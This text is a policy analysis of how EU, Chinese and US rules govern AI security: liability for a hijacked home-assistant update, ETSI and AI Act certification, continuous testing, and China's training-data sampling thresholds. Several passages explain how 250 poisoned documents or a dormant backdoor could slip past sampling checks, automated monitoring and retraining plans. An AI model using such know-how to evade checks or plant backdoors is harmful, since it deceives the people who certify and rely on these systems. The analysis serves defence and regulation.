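The Cyber Resilience Act calls organisations like the foundation "open-source software stewards". A steward must adopt a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it helps to develop the software, it must report exploited vulnerabilities. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. People who contribute code to a project they do not control have no duties under the Act.

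Whether a project counts as commercial depends on how somebody earns money from the software. A donation link does not by itself make a project commercial, but it can become commercial if donations in effect buy access to the software. A company that offers both a free and a paid version, such as the one behind LiteLLM, has a steward's duties for the free version and a manufacturer's duties for the paid one. Sites that only host other people's software are not its suppliers, so PyPI and Hugging Face do not have to check every upload under these rules.

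It seems fair to exempt volunteers, who can't be expected to answer to regulators within 24 hours. But this means that a free tool used by thousands of companies may have nobody with a legal duty to secure it. Each company has to examine the tool for itself. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the tool's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

### A hijacked update to a home assistant

Suppose a German company sells a home hub whose AI assistant controls the heating and hot water. It launched the hub in January 2028, when both laws apply in full. On Monday 6 March, an attacker uses a stolen token to publish a malicious update that makes the assistant ignore the temperature limit. A customer is badly scalded in the shower. The company discovers the update at 10:00 on Tuesday 7 March.

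The company has to report a severe incident, because the attacker put malicious code into its product:

1. By 10:00 on Wednesday 8 March, it sends an early warning through ENISA's platform to the German response team and ENISA. It must mention any suspicion that the cause was criminal.
2. By 10:00 on Friday 10 March, it describes the incident, gives a first assessment and lists what it and its customers can do.
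3. If it sent that notification on 10 March, its final report is due by 10 April.

The company must also warn its customers, and should do so long before Friday, because others could be hurt the next time they shower. If the attacker also exploited a flaw in the update program, the company must report that flaw. If a fix is ready on 9 March, the final report on the flaw is due by 23 March.

The customer can sue the company without knowing how the attacker got in. If she set the water to 38°C and it came out at 65°C, the obvious malfunction creates a presumption of a defect, and scalding is the kind of harm such a defect typically causes.

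The company's best argument is that the attacker's update was never "within its control". The directive defines control partly as supplying an update or consenting to one, and the company did neither. But control also includes being able to supply updates, and the company had that ability. The customer could also argue that the hub was defective from the start if its update program accepted malicious code too easily. Her case looks stronger, although a court will have to decide how the definition applies to a stolen update channel.

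The company can't avoid liability with a clause in its terms of sale. It might pay less if the customer was partly at fault, for instance because she kept using the hot water after reading an urgent warning.

Other businesses may also be liable. If a supplier sold the company a defective update program, the customer can sue the supplier, the company or both. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, she could sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If no responsible business in the EU can be identified, she can ask the shop to name one or to name its own supplier, and the shop becomes liable if it does neither within a month. She can also sue the attacker under ordinary national law if the attacker can be found.

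After paying her, the company can try to recover the money from the supplier, unless the supplier was a small software firm and the company had agreed in their contract to give up that right.

If the flaw was in a free library written by a volunteer, the volunteer does not have to report anything and is not liable under the directive. The company still owes the customer full compensation, because it built the library into the hub.

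## Certifying the security of a system that keeps changing

Certification should help buyers avoid insecure products, whereas liability law compensates people after such products have injured them. An assessor compares a product with a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. But the certificate applies to the version that the assessor tested, and the provider of an AI system may later retrain the model, connect it to new tools or update the documents it uses. Customers can then be relying on a system that nobody has assessed.

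### The ETSI baseline standard

In December 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a general European security standard for AI, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard grew out of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the government wrote partly as the basis for an ETSI standard. In a 2024 public consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

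ETSI first issued the text as a technical specification in April 2025. It then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries before making the specification a full European standard, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). The 13 principles are the same as in the British code, and the sentence on major updates is identical.

ETSI (2025) counts 72 provisions under the 13 principles. "Shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation, which a company can ignore and still conform. In the table, a provision with both words counts as a requirement.

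| Phase | Principles | Main subjects | Provisions | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | Staff training, threats, permissions, human oversight | 26 | 18 |
| Development | 5–9 | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, records, testing | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | 10 | Information for users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | Updates and monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | 13 | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

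About 70% of the provisions on design and development are requirements, compared with three of the eight on maintenance. The standard is therefore least demanding about the period in which an AI system drifts from the tested version.

The supply-chain rules require companies to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and operators (the organisations that run a system) to justify in writing any poorly documented component. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they share and record how they obtained public training data. The rules recommend, but do not require, that they also record the web address and date of each page, which would help to trace poisoned data.

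The standard requires developers to put every system they release through a security assessment, and operators to test it again before deployment. It recommends independent testers but does not require them.

The standard recommends that developers treat a major update "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and test its security again, but it does not define "major". A strict assessor could argue that a retrained model is also a released model, so the general testing requirement applies to it. A developer could reply that this would make the recommendation redundant. Even for small updates, the standard requires a company to check and clean the data again whenever it revises a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This is a sensible defence against the kind of poisoning through ratings that Hillel and colleagues demonstrated.

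Operators must also log what the system and its users do. Analysing the logs for signs of poisoning is only recommended, so an operator can conform without examining them.

These rules would have helped against some of the attacks described above. The standard requires separate development environments in which each program has only the access it needs. LiteLLM's experimental platform had a permanent token for the whole company's code, so it did not meet this requirement. Rerunning evaluations would probably have missed the malicious models on Hugging Face, because ordinary tests don't check what a template adds or what follows the end of a file. The standard mostly helps a developer clean up after an attack that uses poisoned web comments.

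### How an assessor would check conformance

A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to give guidance on evaluating AI systems against the 72 provisions. Soon after the standard came out, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology industry association techUK, described the companion document as still in development. No finished version seems to be public yet, so assessors have to decide for themselves what evidence to accept.

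Some provisions are easy to check. An assessor can look at a company's website to see whether it publishes a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. The requirement that a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is much harder to check, because the standard gives no list of attacks, number of attempts or pass mark. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted most single attacks, but attacks succeeded far more often over a hundred attempts, so one assessor could reasonably pass it and another fail it.

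### No presumption under the AI Act

A company that follows EN 304 223 gets no presumption that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal for that purpose, and it did not ask ETSI to write a standard for the Act. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is addressed only to CEN and CENELEC, which must take ETSI's work into account "as appropriate". EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry for the ETSI standard, lists "None" under related directives or regulations, while the entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft security standard, prEN 18282, names the AI Act.

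ETSI's publicity promises "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act", which could mislead a hurried reader on this point. Alignment means that the two sets of rules have similar aims. A provider can use the standard as evidence of good practice, since regulators must consider the state of the art, but it still has to prove that its measures satisfy Article 15.

### Who checks a high-risk system

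Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. In many cases the provider carries out the assessment itself, but sometimes a notified body must do it, which is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
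| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, exams and loans | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

If the high-risk rules applied today, the provider of a face-recognition system would need a notified body to assess it, because the only AI Act standard cited so far covers quality management, not security or accuracy. But a company selling software that rejects job applicants could do its own assessment with or without such standards.

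The triage assistant may or may not need an outside assessment. Under medical device law, a notified body usually has to assess software that informs medical decisions. If the product somehow fell outside that law and counted as high-risk only because emergency triage is a listed use, the vendor could assess it alone, although the danger to patients would be the same.

An outside assessment can be thorough. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, applies several of the AI Act's inspection powers to regulated products. The notified body can examine the training data, demand further tests and, if other methods fail, obtain the trained model, including its weights. It also audits the provider's quality management periodically. With the weights, an assessor could try the high-temperature sampling that Pallakonda and colleagues used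 to expose a backdoor, though the law does not require this.

Jacobs, Kuch and Deu, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object to this reliance on product laws. They argue that it sorts systems by risk without properly considering the dangers specific to AI, and they doubt that several of the procedures suit AI at all. The objection seems right for security. A product law may require an outside check because a machine can crush a hand, but that danger has little to do with how easily someone could poison the machine's AI model.

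### What counts as a substantial modification

A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product. A system retrained every month would go through 48 or 60 versions in that time. The AI Act deals with this by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment.
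2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

*Recital 128*, in the act's preamble, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. This is slightly stricter than the definition, which requires that compliance "is affected". A provider often can't know whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the new version, so it is safer to test before deciding whether the change qualifies.

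Planned changes do not require a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* applies this rule to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Planned changes are probably also exempt when a vendor retrains a model by hand every month. Manual retraining may not fit the preamble's description of continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but the general definition already excludes planned changes of every kind.

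### A system retrained every month

Suppose the triage vendor starts retraining its assistant monthly. (Medical device law has its own rules on changes, which would apply as well.) Before the first assessment, the vendor writes a plan:

- It will fine-tune the same base model on the nurses' latest marks, after a doctor has checked a sample.
- Each new version must rate 300 urgent test cases without underrating any, and its overall accuracy must stay within one percentage point of the version that the notified body assessed.
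- If a version fails, the hospital keeps the previous one.

| Month | Event | New assessment needed? |
|---|---|---|
| January | The notified body approves the first version and the plan | – |
| February | A routine retraining passes the tests | No, the plan covers it |
| March | A routine retraining fails | No, the vendor does not release it |
| April | The vendor installs a small security fix for its gateway | Probably not |
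| May | The vendor switches to a different base model | Almost certainly |
| June | The assistant starts to recommend treatments | Yes, its purpose has changed |
| July | A thief uses nurses' accounts to add false marks, and the retrained version passes | Arguably, but nobody knows |

In July the vendor follows its plan exactly. A lawyer could argue that the plan covered only genuine marks, so the poisoned version is an unplanned change that affects compliance. That argument does little to protect the patients, because the vendor has no reason to suspect tampering. The exemption covers the routine retraining through which this kind of poison gets into a model.

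The wording of the plan therefore matters. A plan only to "improve the model with new data" would exempt almost any retraining, and a notified body should reject it. The reference point matters too, as it did for the spam filter. A limit of one percentage point below the *previous* version would let accuracy fall by twelve points in a year.

Reassessment after a model change, as in the May entry, can also delay security improvements. Newer models often resist hidden instructions better, as Claude Opus 5 did. If reassessment takes three months, the hospital keeps using the weaker model during that time. Some vendors will put off the switch even longer to avoid the expense of reassessment. A notified body could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance which tests a replacement model must pass, but the vendor would still have to show that the plan was specific enough to qualify.

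### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

The EU also has a general system for certifying digital security. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the Commission can ask ENISA to draft a certification scheme for a type of product, service or process. Once the Commission has adopted the scheme, approved bodies can issue certificates that every member state recognises. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it.

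Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reported in January 2026 that the EU had adopted only one cybersecurity certification scheme in seven years, and that schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity had stalled. The adopted scheme uses the Common Criteria, an international method in which an assessor checks a product against a written list of security claims. The maker of an AI product could use it to certify, say, the product's access controls, but the assessor would not look for poisoning unless the list mentioned it.

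Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certified high-risk system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the certificate covers them. A vendor whose certificate covers only access controls would still have to show separately that it had dealt with poisoning and evasion attacks.

The Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law yet. Mondaq's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience* lists the main changes. ENISA would normally have 12 months to draft a certification scheme after a request. A company could certify its overall security, and the certificate would count towards its duties under the NIS2 Directive. Certification would stay voluntary for now.

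Certifying a whole company could suit AI better than certifying a product, because a company's practices change more slowly than its models. An assessor of LiteLLM, for example, would have been right to examine how the company handled its keys. But a careful company can still build on a base model that someone else has poisoned.

### The 2026 Action Plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, contains nine key actions. Most concern how attackers use AI and how defenders could use it too. On attacks against AI itself, the plan says companies must assess and reduce the risks of poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection in line with the AI Act, but it adds no new requirements.

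Two of the actions involve evaluating AI but not certifying it. In 2027 the Commission will support a European centre for evaluating AI models, including their cybersecurity. The centre will assess the large-scale risks of the most advanced models but, according to a footnote, "will not be a conformity assessment body". ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also to build a secure platform where organisations can test how well AI performs tasks such as scanning for vulnerabilities. The platform is not for testing compliance with the AI Act.

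No AI-specific scheme exists under the Cybersecurity Act, and the Action Plan doesn't announce one. Companies can buy private certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, but these provide little evidence of whether a particular model has a backdoor.

### Is certification worth having?

The best argument for certification is that most buyers can't test an AI system themselves. A hospital choosing between three triage assistants will receive a security brochure from each vendor, describing what that vendor does well. If all three vendors had to address the same 72 points, the hospital could at least see which ones keep no record of training data or have never used an outside tester.

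Certification also puts pressure on companies that the hospital never deals with. Under the ETSI standard, a company that works with an external provider must investigate the provider and should make sure that it follows the standard too. A base-model publisher might ignore one small vendor's questions about its training data, but would find it harder to ignore the same questions from every customer. ETSI also says that a common standard lowers compliance costs. It has an interest in saying so, but answering one set of questions surely costs less than answering thirty.

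The main objection to certification is that it rewards paperwork. Inspecting documents takes less work than simulating attacks, so an assessor short of time will tend to rely on the documents. LiteLLM shows how much these can differ from a system's actual security. By the summer of 2026, its rebuilt release pipeline would have looked good in an audit, and its staff had listed the leaked master key for revocation, but the key still worked. An assessor would have discovered this only by trying it. A certificate issued that summer based on the documents would have reassured customers until the morning of 21 October.

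The other objection is that certificates go out of date at once. This is true of the model but less true of everything around it. A test of the model's January weights is weak evidence about its July weights, but a rule that a nurse reviews every rating that would make a patient wait is still useful in July if the hospital still follows it. Assessors would do better to concentrate on such rules, on who can change the system, and on how quickly the vendor can restore a clean version. They should also try to break the rules instead of only reading them.

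A certificate seems useful as a minimum requirement because it can exclude vendors that have done almost nothing to secure their systems. It becomes harmful if a hospital treats it as a reason to drop its own precautions, such as blocking outgoing connections.

### Continuous testing

An alternative is to keep testing the system for as long as people use it. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes one way to do this:

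1. The organisation lists the laws and standards that apply.
2. It turns each requirement into something a program can measure, with a threshold.
3. Software collects measurements from the system during development and use.
4. The software compares them with the thresholds and reports any failure.
5. The organisation fixes the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the fix worked.

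The provider can run this process itself or bring in an outside assessor, and the system can lose its conforming status when a measurement fails. In the announcement, ETSI (2026) called traditional one-off audits "no longer sufficient" for systems that keep changing. According to the specification, the AI Act does not require continuous auditing, but future harmonised standards probably will. The act does require providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

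For the triage assistant, continuous testing would catch an ordinary decline in accuracy within a month instead of at the next audit. It is weak at the second step, because a program can measure how often the assistant underrates chest pain but not the effect of a trigger that nobody knows about. The poisoned version in July would pass every automated check, no matter how often the checks ran.

Frequent testing also brings statistical problems, even when the vendor tests for the right thing. Take the rule that a new version must get through 300 urgent cases without underrating any. A good version that underrates one case in 1,000 has a probability of

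1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

of failing. With monthly releases, the vendor would block about three good versions a year, and would soon be tempted to run the test again until it passed. A bad version that underrates one case in 100 passes with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. If an attacker managed to poison the data that badly every month, the chance that at least one of twelve versions got through would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Larger tests reduce both errors, but somebody has to pay for them and find enough realistic cases.

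The testing software needs protection too. It has access to the system it measures, just as the Trivy scanner had access to LiteLLM's build system. An intruder who could change the thresholds or delete a failed result could make a poisoned model look safe. A vendor that runs the whole process may also be tempted to choose thresholds it knows it can meet. An outside assessor could keep some test cases secret and change them regularly, so that neither the vendor nor an attacker could prepare for them. This would cost more than self-assessment, but much less than a full assessment every month.

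## China's sampling rule for training data and the United States' guidance

European law leaves most thresholds for AI security to providers and assessors, while China's standard for generative AI sets exact numbers. A company must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, and must later check at least 4,000 items of the training data by hand. These numbers suit the standard's main purpose, which is to control what chatbots say, but a manual check of that size would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents. The US federal government sets no such test and offers companies voluntary guidance.

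### From technical document to national standard

China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes them as the regulations that directly govern such services. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires its provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

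The Measures don't explain how to do the assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the assessment standard comes from TC260-003. This document is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025) issued a national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025, keeps the main thresholds and adds detailed instructions for assessors.

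The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so departing from it does not in itself break the law. But a provider can hardly ignore it in practice, because the standard supports the filing process. Under TC260-003, a provider that files a service assesses itself against every provision, or hires someone to do so, and submits the report. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, sign a self-assessment. A provider that misses a requirement must explain why, and may show that another measure achieves the same effect. The document contains no rule on how many failures the regulator will accept.

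### The 5% rule and the other checks

A "source" can be a website's domain, a company that sells data or an open dataset. The provider samples each source before collecting from it, then samples the collected data. The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal or "unhealthy" content that count towards the 5%, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. It sets no sample size for this check, so a provider could in principle judge a website by 20 pages.

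The fixed sample sizes belong to later checks, which apply separately to each type of data, such as text or images.

| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | None set | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
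| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 test questions | At least 95% refused |

A provider that passes the 5% test must still filter the bad content out of all its training data, using methods such as keyword lists, classifiers and manual checks.

### The chance of finding 250 documents

Suppose a provider has a corpus of 100 million documents, and an attacker has slipped in 250 poisoned ones, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues at every model size. One document in 400,000 is then poisoned. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one of them is

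P = 1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. In 99 out of 100 such checks, the inspectors would never see a poisoned document.

| Sample | Poisoned documents expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 277,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1.19 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 25 | Almost 100% |

A person reading one document a minute for eight hours a day would need about ten working years to read all 1.19 million.

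The software check in the last row covers a tenth of the corpus and would almost certainly include some of the poison. However, the software looks for forbidden keywords and 29 listed categories of harmful content, and the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used fit none of those categories well. Slanted claims about a company's products might count as false information or unfair competition, if the classifier could detect that they were false.

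The corpus would pass both checks even if the provider recognised every poisoned document in the samples. The manual check allows 160 bad items out of 4,000, and the software check allows 200,000 out of 10 million, far more than the 25 poisoned documents in the larger sample. The 5% rule has the same weakness. It rejects a source only if more than 5% of its content is bad, and 250 poisoned pages make up exactly 5% of a website with 5,000 pages. The provider would have to filter out any bad pages it recognised, but it could keep the rest of the site and would not have to ask who had written the bad pages.

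### A rule for controlling content

The sampling rule's drafters were mostly trying to solve a problem other than backdoors, so it would be unfair to call the rule a failed defence against backdoors. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, usually chose "safety" because the drafters discuss accidents and unforeseen problems much more often than deliberate sabotage. Political control was also an obvious aim, given the list of forbidden content.

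For that purpose, 4,000 items is a sensible sample. If 5% of a corpus is unacceptable, inspectors should find about 200 bad items, well above the 160 allowed, so the corpus has only about a 0.2% chance of passing. If 3% is unacceptable, the corpus will almost always pass. The check measures common content well, but a backdoor can work with very rare content. The manual sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of an attacker's documents only if there were about 75,000 of them.

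Other parts of the standard are more useful against tampering:

- **Records of origin.** Providers must keep records for data they collect themselves. Assessors examine at least 1,000 items, and every one needs details such as its source and the time of collection. The European ETSI standard only recommends recording the address and date of each page.
- **Linked data.** If a dataset is only a list of links, the provider must treat whatever the links lead to as its own collection. The second check therefore covers the pictures that the provider actually downloaded, including any that the new owner of an expired domain has swapped. A harmless-looking picture with the wrong caption would still pass.
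- **Bought data.** A provider may not use commercial data if the seller can't vouch for its source, quality and safety with supporting documents.
- **Labelling.** The person who labels an example and the person who reviews it must be different people, which makes it harder for one dishonest employee to poison a dataset.
- **Attacks on inputs.** Providers must monitor what reaches the model for injection and adversarial attacks.

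TC260-003 also requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model to choose one that the regulator has on file. On a strict reading, this rule would have kept the five malicious Hugging Face models out of any filed service, since an altered copy is no longer the filed model.

The 2025 standard adds a requirement to inspect models regularly for backdoors and to deal with any that are found, for example by fine-tuning or unlearning. This is a real step beyond controlling content, but assessors only check for a written detection method and records of its use. The standard specifies how many questions a chatbot should refuse, but it includes no test with planted backdoors and no pass mark for detecting them, so a provider could satisfy the assessor with a method that fails to detect backdoors.

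Providers must also repeat their own assessment after an "important" update, which the standard does not define. In its introduction to the standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A companion standard, GB/T 45652, deals specifically with training data. CSET translated a draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but had not found a public copy of the final text at that time.

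These documents cover only services offered to the public. They could apply if a Shanghai hospital put the triage assistant in an app for patients, but probably would not if only its nurses used the assistant.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

China's Cybersecurity Law applies more widely. It requires network operators to protect their networks from interference and their data from theft and tampering, which should cover an intruder who alters a company's training data or weights. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine for failing in these duties to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), for failures with the gravest consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main function.

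The amendments also added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The article does not specifically require companies to prevent poisoning, so the detailed requirements still come from the Interim Measures and the standards.

### American guidance on data

The closest US counterpart to the Chinese data rules is the data security guidance that the NSA, CISA and their partners published in May 2025. It deals with tampering much more directly than the Chinese rules do, but it is not binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review the guidance.

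The guidance covers both of the web-poisoning methods that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, and recommends cleaning data before every round of training or fine-tuning. It also advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. Few organisations could properly check billions of pages, so following this advice strictly would rule out most of the data used to train today's language models. The NSA and its partners admit they can't yet prescribe exact methods for filtering such data, and call the filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

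Two pieces of advice in the guidance look weak. The first is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The guidance limits this to cases with few poisoned examples, but extra clean data did not help even in the 250-document experiment, published five months later. The second is to treat abrupt change as a sign of an attack and gradual change as a sign of data drift, the natural change in a system's inputs over time. A dormant backdoor would cause neither kind of change, and the fraudster's slow retraining of the spam filter would have looked like drift.

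### NIST's unfinished documents

NIST is working on more detailed guidance. Its titles are confusing because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The documents still concern ordinary AI systems.

The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It has three parts, "Secure", "Detect" and "Thwart". The underlying framework is voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as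 "Reviewing Comments".

The second project could eventually bind federal agencies, which must use NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for their own systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes plans for overlays that adapt the catalogue to five situations: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlays are meant to protect components such as training data and model weights. The latest text on the project page is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. The page lists no draft for agents, which are more exposed to hidden instructions.

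On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft includes a new index of attacks on agents and has a comment period until 18 December. Like the earlier edition, it is a reference work and imposes no duties.

### Early access for the government

In June 2026 the US president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

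The government's tests will measure how well a model can attack computers, but they aren't designed to detect whether somebody has tampered with the model. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. That instruction doesn't cover people who attack AI systems, though the same anti-hacking law can apply to them.

### California's SB 53

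California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law that comes closest to a duty against tampering. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models from "unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by outsiders or their own staff. That covers an intruder who edits the weights before release, but probably not someone who posts a web comment to poison training data. It must also explain how the developer takes account of national standards, which could give NIST's voluntary documents some indirect influence.

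Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Tampering with the weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt would usually not have to report it under this category. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

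Congress has passed nothing comparable. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress in early December 2026 would let a federal regulator evaluate and block dangerous models. Those central powers are not specifically aimed at tampering.

### Who must act, and what happens if they don't

| | China | US federal government | California |
|---|---|---|---|
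| Who must act | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Federal agencies, for their own systems | Developers of the largest models |
| Checks before release | Samples of training data, answers and refusals, plus records of backdoor inspections | Voluntary tests of hacking ability | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risks |
| After a breach | Warnings, orders to correct faults, suspension of the service, or fines under other laws | No penalty for ignoring the guidance | Up to $1 million per violation |

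The main advantage of China's rules is that they can apply to a small company with a popular chatbot, while California's main duties apply only to a handful of very large developers. The Chinese regulator also has a stronger threat than a fine, because a service that requires a filing can't lawfully launch until the provider completes it. The drawback is that the same process gives the government control over political speech, which has nothing to do with protecting a model from attackers.

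Still, the Chinese regulator could add a better security test without changing its process much. It could require a planting test like the one suggested for the triage vendor, with each provider reporting how many of 250 marked documents got through its filters. The regulator would learn far more about poisoning from this than from reading another 4,000 random items. An American company can already run the test voluntarily, and a customer such as the triage vendor can ask for the result before signing a contract.
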